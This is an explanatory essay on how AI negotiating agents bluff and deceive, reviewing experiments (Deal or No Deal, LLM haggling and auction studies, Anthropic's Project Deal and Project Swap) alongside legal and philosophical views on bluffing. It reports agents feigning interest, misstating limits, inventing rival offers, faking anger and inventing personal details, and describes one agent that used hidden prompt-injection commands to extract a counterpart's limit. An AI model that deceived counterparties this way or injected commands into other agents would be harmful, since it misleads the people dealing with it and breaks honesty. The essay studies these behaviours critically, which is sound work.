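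In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in ordinary English. Each player had private values for the items, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each. Every item was worth something to at least one player. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues between people hired online, then trained a small neural network to imitate what people wrote. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. To improve it, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a copy bargained repeatedly with the original network and training made the messages that led to high scores more likely. They also had the program plan each message by drafting ten candidates, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the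 candidate with the best average result.

The table shows the average scores when the programs bargained with people, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Program | Program's score | Person's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

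The program with both improvements got better terms than its human partners when they reached a deal, 8.0 points to 7.1. But so many people walked away that it averaged slightly less than the imitator overall, and its partners averaged much less than the imitator's partners. The program had trained against the imitator, which gave in more easily than people do.

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of feigned interest, though they give no count. In their published example, a program and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the program. It first asked for all the books and hats, offering the person the ball. The person refused, writing that the ball was "not going to give me anything", though it was worth 2 points to them. The program replied that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person agreed,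 and the program scored 10 points to the person's 6.

This is weaker evidence of feigned interest than it first appears, because a merely greedy program could have opened with the same demand. The evidence would be more convincing if the trained programs had asked for worthless items more often than the imitator did, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. The program also wrote nothing false, since it did need the hats and an offer isn't a factual claim. The person's remark about the ball was closer to a lie.

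### How feigned interest changes a deal

Suppose agents A and B have to divide one book, two hats and three balls, which they value as follows.

| | The book | Each hat | Each ball | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| **Agent B** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

If A admits that it doesn't want the hats, B can take them and A can take the book. They might then split the balls two to one in A's favour. A scores 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 and B scores 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

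Now suppose A pretends to want the hats. B values them most, so it offers the book and all three balls in return. A scores 10 and B scores 6.

The total has risen from 15 to 16, because the third ball is worth 2 to A but only 1 to B. A researcher who judged the agents by their combined score would therefore count the pretence as an improvement, although B has lost a point. Another common test is that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Both deals pass, so this test wouldn't reveal the problem either.

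A could have asked for the book and all the balls without pretending anything. B might have agreed, because 6 points are better than none. But B would have known that A was giving up nothing, and could have held out for a ball.

The tactic can also backfire. If B believes A and offers both hats in exchange for everything else, A has to refuse what it said it wanted or accept a deal worth nothing to it. This was less of a risk in the Facebook task because every item was worth something to at least one agent, so an agent that didn't want the hats could infer that its partner did. A person haggling over used furniture can't be sure that the other side wants the items they don't want themselves.

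### Whether the programs copied the tactic

Libratus learned to bluff without human examples, but the Facebook programs learned their English from people, so it is harder to tell where their feigned interest came from.

Lewis and colleagues thought the people in their data were generally honest, and pointed out that the imitator would therefore give a deceptive message a low probability, even though the message might earn a high reward. This suggests that the programs found the tactic through reward. However, the planning program could choose only among messages its language model had drafted, and people told to try hard for points had some reason to exaggerate, as the person with the ball did. The programs most likely learned the wording from people and used it more often because it was rewarded.

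The researchers wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. It is less clear whether the agents intended to deceive. The planning program predicted its partner's replies and chose messages for their effect, which resembles intention. But it chose them to get a better deal, and it had no separate model of what its partner believed. The standard definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes, so it is hard to apply here. Feigned interest would still count as deception under Park and colleagues' broader definition if the programs used the tactic regularly and it misled people.

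Whether the program intends to deceive matters little to the person who loses a ball, but it affects how developers can prevent the tactic. Instructing a program not to intend deception may do nothing if it has no such intention. Changing the reward, or checking the program's requests against what it actually values, could work either way.

People were more annoyed when the programs began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that messages with these phrases usually came at the end of conversations in the human data, so the programs learned that partners rarely argued with them. The habit misleads the other side about whether they have reached an agreement, much as a poker player misleads an opponent by saying "I guess I call" and then folding.

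### What agents say about their own prices

Current language models can make more explicit claims about their position than the Facebook programs did. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer and seller had a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both sides wrote a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid at least matched the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

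The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price or only its likely range. Each model played both roles, with 80 negotiations for each arrangement. GPT-5.2 read the conversations and rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). An agent that withheld damaging information without lying would score 2.

When only one side knew both prices, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models. The judge often found misleading claims but seldom outright lies. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", which most people would regard as ordinary sales talk. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller lied about its minimum, overstating it by about a dollar. Opus 4.7 was the least honest model overall, with an average of 1.11. A second judge, GLM 5.2, also rated it least honest but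 counted more statements as lies, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

This dishonesty did not seem to help. With all five models, the side that knew less got the better deal, which is the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts. For example, when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both prices and the buyer didn't, the buyer took about 70% of the available gain.

The researchers attribute this mainly to the prices the agents named. An uninformed agent's opening offer was beyond what the other side could accept in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5 to 7% when both sides were informed. Its ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible.

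The researchers also removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, leaving only the prices. This roughly halved the disadvantage of informed sellers, so their messages hadn't helped them. It made little difference to informed buyers. All these results come from models bargaining with copies of themselves, and a misleading claim might work better against a different opponent.

### Training an agent for profit

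Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the gain from each deal, regardless of what it wrote. When they trained only the buyer, prices moved in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When they trained only the seller, prices moved in its favour by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

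The trained buyer seems to have got better prices through its messages, because its advantage almost vanished when the researchers removed them. The trained seller relied more on aggressive prices. Without messages, it kept its price advantage but closed far fewer deals (2.5% instead of 63% in one arrangement).

The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself. The trained model closed fewer deals than the original, which lost up to 14% of the available gain when one side knew more than the other. In the deals that did close, sellers did better than buyers.

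This is good evidence that rewarding profit alone can make an agent less honest. Honesty also dropped for goods in higher price ranges. But the researchers tested only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown. The loss of honesty is also avoidable in principle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 system by Liao and colleagues, who added a falsehood detector and adjusted the reward to suppress lying.

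### Invented alternatives and false urgency

A bargainer's best argument is often that it has an alternative to the deal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) examined how often models invent such alternatives. They simulated the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000, where the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. They had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate against itself 100 times and compared the models with people who had faced the same situation.

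The model o4-mini invented an alternative in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. Each model took part in 100 negotiations, so o4-mini did this in about seven, too few to conclude that it lies more than people do. Such tactics became more common when the researchers left out details about the house and comparable sales. Models may make up arguments when they have fewer real ones, though the study doesn't establish that this was the reason.

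Several models also had the opposite fault of being too open, which can hurt the person an agent represents. As sellers, they often revealed their reservation price (the least they would accept) early, although their instructions forbade it. GPT-4.1-mini was one of these models, and its median sale price was $225,000, exactly the seller's reservation price. People settled at $230,000, halfway between the seller's and buyer's limits.

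Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but stronger agents have since made that finding out of date. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business school cases, found that leading agents negotiate at the level of MBA students.

Another experiment selected agents for their ability to get lower prices. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave buyers rules for moving between seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness and happiness. At each turn, the prompt included the current state in a line like "You feel angry". Buyers earned a reward for saving money, and a larger one for doing it quickly. The researchers kept the most successful rules, combined and altered them, and tested them again.

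In one test, average savings rose from 11.4% after one round of this process to 41.7% after five. Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers without emotional instructions, but these emotions also made talks more likely to fail. The selected emotions are a pretence, much like feigned interest, because the buyer's anger is used to lower the price and isn't a response to anything the seller did.

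Long and colleagues also report that one seller threatened to raise the price if the buyer did not commit within five rounds, and that others lied about a product's condition or the demand for it. The paper attributes these tactics to selection for price, but that doesn't fit its design, because only the buyers evolved. The sellers were ordinary models without emotional instructions. They may have been reacting to unusually difficult buyers, or they may have used the same tactics with everyone.

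### Warmth, toughness and hidden commands

Large competitions between agents suggest that agents can do well without making misleading claims. A person might have some reason to tolerate such claims if a good deal required them.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job offer, though MIT Sloan puts the number at over 180,000.

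Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points overall. When agents did reach a deal, however, warm agents got less from it and dominant agents got more. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end in deadlock. Participants chose their own instructions, so some of warmth's apparent benefit may come from other things in the warm agents' instructions.

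The agent that claimed the most value for itself had instructions called "Inject+Voss", which combined a prompt injection with advice from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. A prompt injection is text that a language model mistakes for a command. The agent embedded commands in its messages that tricked its counterpart into revealing what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the counterpart then proposed anything worse, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?"

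The hidden command resembles the fake administrator's command in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, except that a participant thought of it and used it to win. Voss's question would also put pressure on a person, but the hidden command works only on software. The competition also scored how the other side felt, and counterparts rated the agent among the worst 4% to deal with, which ruined its overall ranking. Without that part of the score, the trick would have worked very well.

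The overall winner's instructions instead told the agent to reason step by step, before negotiating, about its goals, its limits, a range of acceptable prices and what the other side might want. They also included protections against attempts to extract this plan. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how counterparts felt about it.

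Economists at Yale compared different models rather than different instructions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations in which each of five leading models bargained with every other as buyer and as seller. Neither side knew the other's reservation price, and sometimes no deal could benefit both. The agents made binding offers separately from their messages, so the researchers could measure results without interpreting the conversation.

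The best model opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually. It got the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. Conceding slowly works partly because the seller doesn't know how much a buyer will pay. If the seller starts at $100 and comes down in small steps, a keen buyer may accept $90 while a reluctant one waits for $65. A seller that drops straight to $65 gets that price from both. As buyers, models that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gains and the fewest deals.

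This need not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because an agent can open with an extreme price and still be friendly and willing to move. The dominant agents seem to have had trouble reaching agreement at all, whereas the best model in the Yale tournament conceded at the right times.

In December 2026, Yale highlighted an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, presumably the study by Bergemann and colleagues. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) quotes the university as calling the findings "some of the clearest answers yet" about which system comes out ahead and why. The findings are less clear about honesty, because Bergemann and colleagues measured prices and deals, not whether messages were true. The winning model may have made false statements, although its strategy did not require any.

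### Hard bargaining and fraud

Very different acts count as negotiation in these experiments. Nobody suffered a real loss in the simulated sales, but some of the same acts would be unlawful between real parties. The details vary by country, but a person generally commits fraud if they knowingly make a false statement of fact to get someone to agree to a contract, and the other person relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

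| Act | What makes it misleading | If real parties did it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening far from one's reservation price | Usually nothing | Lawful hard bargaining |
| Feigning interest in something worthless | A false impression, often without a false statement | Normally lawful |
| Feigning anger | A false impression of one's mood | Normally lawful |
| Misstating one's reservation price | A false statement about one's own limits | Often lawful, but still a lie |
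| Inventing a rival offer | A false statement of fact | Possibly fraud |
| Lying about a product's condition | A false statement about the goods | Usually fraud or misrepresentation |
| Extracting a limit with a hidden command | Interference with the other side's software | Unsettled, possibly unlawful |

The seller's warning that the price would rise is harder to classify. It is a legitimate threat if the seller means it and a false deadline if not. EU consumer law forbids traders from using false deadlines to rush customers into a decision.

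A false reservation price and an invented rival offer are both lies meant to move the price, but they differ in how well the other side can guard against them. Experienced bargainers expect each other to exaggerate their limits, and they can test a stated limit by making an offer. A claim that someone else has offered $233,000 for the house concerns an event outside the conversation, so the buyer can't check it by haggling. If she believes it, she may pay more than she otherwise would. Professional rules for lawyers make a similar distinction.

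Feigned interest fits the definition of gamesmanship best. The law and the rules of the Facebook task both allow it, though a partner who discovered it might well resent it. An invented offer or a lie about the goods is closer to cheating, because it can be illegal even if the agent's instructions don't mention lying. An agent guided only by its reward has no basis for distinguishing between feigned interest and false claims.

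### Whether agents should reveal everything

If agents disclosed their reservation prices and preferences, neither side could feign interest or lie about its limits, and both could look for the best deal together. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested the effect of this information by giving ten models different amounts of it while keeping the markets and rules the same. They instructed each agent to maximise its own gain.

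In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one final price. The highest bid was paired with the lowest asking price, and so on down the list, and each pair traded if the bid was high enough. In one version, agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost, while in the other they knew everyone's exact figures. The table shows the share of the possible gains that the markets achieved.

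| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The agents did worse because each side used the information to demand more, not because they had become worse at finding suitable partners. Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer would pay up to 80. If they know little about each other, the seller might ask 40 and the buyer might bid 60, so they trade. If the seller knows about the 80 and the buyer knows about the 20, the seller may ask 70 while the buyer bids 30. They then don't trade, and lose a gain of 60 they could have shared. The same thing happened when different models bargained with each other. All six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tried did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

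When two agents could talk and exchange several goods, the effect of disclosing exact values depended on the model. Disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's combined gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. It helped more in complicated exchanges. With ten kinds of goods, it improved the results of nine models and barely changed the tenth's, presumably because the agents could no longer find the best trades by guesswork.

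In bargaining over a single item, disclosure sometimes led to more deals but less even splits. With up to six messages, disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. In this setting, seven of the ten models did better with full information on a measure that counted both agreement and an even split.

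These results are evidence against a general rule that agents should reveal everything. They don't support secrecy in general either, since agents in the better auctions still knew the rankings, and full disclosure often helped in the other settings. The researchers themselves also gave the information to every agent at once. An agent that volunteered its limit to a counterpart that kept quiet might do even worse, as GPT-4.1-mini's house sellers seem to have done.

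The results also don't give agents a reason to lie. A buyer's agent may need to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000, but the seller doesn't need to know the higher figure. The agent can refuse to discuss the limit without falsely claiming that it is $600. Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the agents' exact values to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the largest total gain. The exchange went ahead only if both agents accepted it. This came close to the best possible result without requiring the agents to reveal their values to each other.

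## Agents that negotiate on a person's behalf

When an agent bluffs for someone, the person who gains from the bluff isn't the one making it. Suppose Maya wants a second-hand coat and tells her AI agent to pay at most $1,000. The private seller is asking $1,100 and also has a hat for sale, which is worthless to Maya. Her agent could write any of these:

- "I can't go above 900." This understates Maya's limit by $100.
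- "I have another offer at 850." Nobody else has offered her such a coat.
- "I really want the hat." The agent plans to give up the hat later in return for a cheaper coat.

Bargaining agents made similar claims in experiments, but they had no real client who might have wanted or regretted them.

### Whose bluff it is

If Maya had sent a friend, she would generally be liable for what the friend said within the authority she gave, including lies she hadn't ordered. The friend could be liable too. An AI agent can't pay damages, so that leaves Maya and the companies that developed or ran the agent as the ones who might have to. Ordinary contract and fraud law still applies to the people involved, so Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an account of a market in which agents traded for the company's employees, overstates the problem a little when it warns that legal frameworks for such agents "simply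 don't exist yet". But it is unclear how courts would divide the blame.

Moral responsibility depends more on what Maya asked for. If she told the agent to invent a rival offer, the lie is hers, just as if she had dictated it in a letter. If she only asked for the lowest possible price, she chose the goal, and the agent's training and instructions determined the means. She might be appalled to learn how it got the price, or she might have preferred not to know.

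Agents sometimes invent facts without being asked to. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent blamed a slow reply on life getting busy "with moving into my new place", and mentioned a chair that was a long story. Anthropic thinks Claude invented these details because it was playing a person chatting online. CICERO's remark about its girlfriend probably had a similar cause. The Project Deal agent gained no advantage from the invention, but it gave a colleague a false story about an employee's life.

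### What people allow an agent to do

*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) reports three online studies of which tactics people would authorise an agent to use. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). A deception score combined the ratings for ten of these tactics, including hiding one's real limit, exaggerating one's alternatives, misrepresenting one's interests and expressing anger to win concessions.

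In the first study, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house. Those told they would program an agent to do it had an average deception score of 4.17, compared with 3.86 for those told they would negotiate themselves. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The difference also reflects more than willingness to lie, because the deception score combines withholding information with misrepresentation. Someone who would let an agent keep quiet about a limit could score as high as someone who would let it make false claims. Participants readily accepted withholding information, which averaged 5.09, but were less accepting of misrepresentation, which averaged 3.69.

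The effect depended on experience. Among people who would negotiate for themselves, those who considered themselves experienced endorsed deception more, but experience made no reliable difference among people who would use an agent. Novices were therefore more willing to have an agent deceive for them than to do it themselves. They may feel less responsible when an agent speaks for them. They may also doubt that they could lie convincingly, in which case the agent removes a practical obstacle rather than a moral one.

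An earlier study by Celso de Melo and colleagues found the opposite, that people treated others more fairly when they acted through an agent. Its participants had to specify how their agent would respond to every possible offer, whereas Mell and colleagues asked about general tactics. Mell and colleagues suggest that working through every offer made people think about fairness, while a general tactic is easier to rationalise. If so, a company that asks users to choose from a short list of tactics may get harsher instructions than one that asks them about particular deals.

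The second study, with 173 people, found a difference between agent and self in the same direction (4.00 against 3.74), but too small to rule out chance. People with more negotiating experience again endorsed deception more. They also tended to describe their experiences as more pleasant, which counts against the idea that bad experiences make people deceptive. But among people with equal amounts of experience, those who remembered it as more unpleasant endorsed deception more.

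In the third study, 190 people filled in the list as instructions for their own agent, then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they thought was another participant's agent. Some faced a tough agent that began by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while others faced a fair one. Half the agents of each kind were polite and half were rude. When one participant complained that an offer "sucks", a rude agent could answer, "Well, so does your face!" None of the agents lied or withheld information. Participants could then revise their instructions.

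| Agent they faced | Deception score before | Deception score after | Points the participant earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 | 24.7 |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 | 30.0 |

Rudeness made no reliable difference. Support for deception fell significantly after people negotiated with a fair agent, but its rise after a tough agent was not statistically significant on its own. Mell and colleagues' conclusion that a tough negotiation makes people "embrace deception" is therefore stronger than their figures support. People who met fair agents also happened to start with higher scores, so part of their fall may be ordinary drift back towards the average. The study supports the milder claim that a single negotiation can change the instructions people give, and that fair treatment may make those instructions more honest.

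### Carr's comparison with poker

Many people who would authorise the false limit of $900 would probably say that everyone in business does it. Albert Carr gave the classic version of this defence in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. His argument has four main steps:

1. Poker has its own ethics. Players hide their strength and deceive each other, and nobody thinks worse of them for it.
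2. Deception is acceptable in poker because everyone at the table expects it. A false statement stops being a lie when all sides understand that nobody expects the truth.
3. Business is also a game, with its own rules, and the people in it expect bluffing too.
4. A business person who bluffs within the law therefore does nothing wrong, and one who never bluffs accepts a heavy disadvantage.

The third step is the weakest. Professional buyers may expect bluffs from each other, but business also affects customers, job applicants and people who sell something once in ten years. These people haven't agreed to play, and many don't know there is a game. Maya's seller may take "I can't go above 900" as a plain fact, especially if she assumes that software reports what it has been told.

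Many people also can't walk away from a negotiation. Someone who dislikes bluffing can give up poker without losing anything else, but a tenant negotiating a lease or a worker negotiating pay has to deal with somebody, and may have only one realistic option. Even if they know the other side is bluffing, that doesn't mean they have consented to it.

The fourth step also fits poker badly. Carr treats the law as the rules of the game and permits whatever it allows, but poker players condemn angle shooting even where their rules allow it. An invented rival offer resembles angle shooting more than bluffing because the existence of another seller, unlike Maya's limit, is not like a hidden hand.

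Later philosophers defended bluffing on narrower grounds. Thomas Carson argued in 1993 that negotiators may misstate their limits when they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same. In 2003, Fritz Allhoff rejected Carr's comparison with games but argued that bluffing about limits is acceptable because both negotiators would rationally endorse it. Neither argument easily justifies inventing offers.

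Carson's condition would be demanding for an AI agent. If the seller claims that she can't take less than $1,050, Maya's agent might reasonably suspect a bluff and answer with one. If she explains that she needs $850 for her rent and the agent believes her, it no longer has that excuse for bluffing. An agent that always assumes its counterpart is bluffing would satisfy the condition too easily.

### The rule for lawyers

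Lawyers have debated how to negotiate on someone else's behalf for much longer than AI developers have. In "Machiavelli and the Bar" (1980), the law professor James White compared negotiators to poker players, because each "hopes that his opponent will overestimate the value of his hand". He thought misleading the other side about one's settling point was part of the job, which made it hard to write a rule requiring complete candour.

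The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most US states have adopted in some form, prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to another person while representing a client. A material fact is roughly one that would matter to the other person's decision. Lawyers must also disclose a material fact when necessary to avoid helping a client commit a crime or fraud, unless their duty of confidentiality forbids it.

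The official comment on the rule adds that, under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", people do not ordinarily take statements such as estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. It also says that lawyers generally have no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts, though a half-truth can count as a misrepresentation.

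A lawyer acting for Maya could therefore probably say "I can't go above 900", because it concerns what she would accept. "I really want the hat" is probably allowed too, because it concerns how much she values it. Inventing another offer at $850 is not allowed, because the offer's existence is a matter of fact and could easily change what the seller does. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), a landlord had told a tenant that someone else was offering much more for the premises. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the tenant could sue for deceit if this was false.

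Maya's permission would not help the lawyer, because a client decides whether to settle and at what price but can't authorise the lawyer to break Rule 4.1. The limit on a human agent's loyalty therefore doesn't depend on the client's conscience.

The comment works much like the conventionalist view of sport, in which a written rule binds as the participants understand it, and it has the same weakness when a newcomer doesn't know the conventions. Two lawyers settling a lawsuit can both discount a stated limit because they know the convention, but someone selling a coat may never have heard of it, and the rule protects her only when a statement is one that lawyers regard as factual.

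Lawyers may soon have to apply these rules to their own software. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) discusses whether "rogue" behaviour by general-purpose models holds lessons for legal practice. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI applied lawyers' existing duties of supervision to the technology, so a lawyer who sends an agent to negotiate can't simply blame the agent for an offer it invented.

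### An account based on trust

In "When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?" (2021), Tae Wan Kim and colleagues proposed that the answer depends on whether there is an "invitation of trust". A speaker who invites someone to rely on her word and then lies betrays that person. If neither side has invited such trust, as in much haggling over prices, a false statement need not be a betrayal.

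Whether a statement invites trust depends partly on culture, so an agent trained on negotiations in one country may misjudge what people expect in another. People may also expect different things from an AI negotiator than from a human one. If sellers assume that software doesn't bluff, Maya's agent might wrong them with a bluff that would have been harmless from Maya.

The false claim about a limit usually passes this test between experienced hagglers, because they don't ask each other to believe such claims. It fails if the agent adds that it is being completely open, or if it has introduced itself as an honest assistant. The invented offer from another seller usually fails, because such a specific claim is useful only if the listener relies on it.

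While the two sides are haggling, the agent's enthusiasm for the hat invites no more trust than a low opening bid. But if the agent has just suggested that each side say honestly what it cares about, so that they can find a deal that suits both, the same words, "I really want the hat", exploit trust that the agent asked for.

| Statement | Carr's view | Model Rule 4.1 | Trust-based account |
|---|---|---|---|
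| "I can't go above 900" | An ordinary bluff | Probably allowed | Allowed if neither side invites belief |
| "I have another offer at 850" | Allowed only if lawful, which is doubtful | Forbidden | Usually wrong |
| "I really want the hat" | An ordinary bluff | Probably allowed | Wrong if the agent has asked for openness |

The trust-based account explains the hat better than the lawyers' rule does, but it has trouble with dishonest practices that have become customary. If agents invented rival offers so often that nobody believed them, the claims would no longer invite trust, and the account would seem to permit them. Its defenders could answer that the agents did wrong while they were destroying that trust, and that newcomers would still be deceived. The account also barely addresses people who can't walk away from a negotiation, such as a tenant who distrusts every word from a landlord's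 agent but still has to sign.

### Two markets run by agents

Carr's comparison fits Project Deal better than it fits most business. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees volunteered to let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each had $100 to spend, and they all knew the agents would haggle. Claude asked each of them what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then negotiated in the company's Slack channels without consulting anyone.

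The researchers ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One all-Opus version was the real market, whose trades the employees carried out. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

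One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bicycle, announced that it had up to $100 to spend, and then pleaded poverty. The seller's agent suggested $75 for a folding bike, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65. The hard-luck story was false, but it was obviously an act. Announcing the $100 budget mattered more for Rowan, because it revealed to the seller how much he might pay.

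Other employees gave more ordinary instructions. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to bargain hard and start with low offers. Aggressive instructions brought no reliable benefit. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less. With so few people, the study could have missed a small effect.

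The choice of model mattered more. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, with a median price of $12. Haiku sold one person's broken bike for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

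The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Rules against bluffing would not solve this problem, because a person with a weak agent can lose money to a strong one that never says anything false, much as a beginner loses to Pluribus at poker. The loss is also harder to notice than in poker, where the beginner sees his chips disappear. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 has no reason to think that another agent would have got $65.

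Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could score the results. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

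*AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that agents told to be ruthless had a slight edge. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. A lawyer would need a client's permission to give away part of a settlement to please the other side. The agents' generosity was easier to justify because the event was meant to give everyone a book they would enjoy. In an ordinary sale, though, an agent that is generous with its user's money may be disloyal to that user, which may be as bad as being unfair to the other side out of greed.

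The agents were also often mistaken about what their users wanted. An agent ranked two books in the same order as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, and blames most of the market's shortcomings on missing information rather than poor trading. These mistakes make feigned interest hard to detect. If an agent claims that its user would love a book she has ranked near the bottom, it may be bluffing or mistaken.

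### Negotiation norms and signed mandates

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. In *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article about the report, Colliander (2026) describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side.

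A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how often an agent should check with its user. Checking can prevent mistakes like one in Project Deal, where an agent that couldn't consult anyone bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. But an agent that asks about every offer saves its user little work.

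According to 凤凰网, the company also wanted agents to be sceptical of their counterparts without becoming paranoid. A trusting agent may reveal its user's limit to anyone who asks cleverly, while a very suspicious one will reject honest information that could have led to a better deal, and may conclude that every counterpart deserves to be deceived.

Another person close to the company said it had also explored having users provide a signed document confirming the task their agent had accepted and the rules it had to follow. Human agents have long worked under similar mandates. Maya's document might allow her agent to pay up to $1,000, require it to ask her before buying anything except the coat, and forbid it to mention offers that don't exist.

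Such a document would make it clearer who was responsible for a bluff. If Maya had signed a permission to understate her limit, she couldn't later claim that the agent had surprised her. If the agent invented an offer that the mandate prohibited, the developer would be more at fault. But this works only if people read what they sign. The list of tactics that Mell and colleagues used already resembles such a form, and people's answers shifted after one ten-minute negotiation. Someone who fills in a mandate just after a bitter argument with a car dealer might permit things she would reject a week later.

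A mandate is also an agreement only between Maya and her agent. The seller hasn't signed it, so Maya's permission can't make an invented offer acceptable, any more than a client's permission frees a lawyer from Rule 4.1. The mandate could protect the seller if she were allowed to see part of it. Maya might let her agent show the rule against invented offers while keeping the $1,000 private. If the seller had some way to check that the agent was following that rule, she could believe the agent when it truthfully reported another offer, which would help Maya too.

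### A model that works for both sides

Even with agents and mandates of this kind, each side still tries to learn more than it reveals. Negotiators often miss good deals because they hide information that would help them both. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a neutral language model that hears from both sides in confidence. A fiduciary is someone with a duty to act in another's interest.

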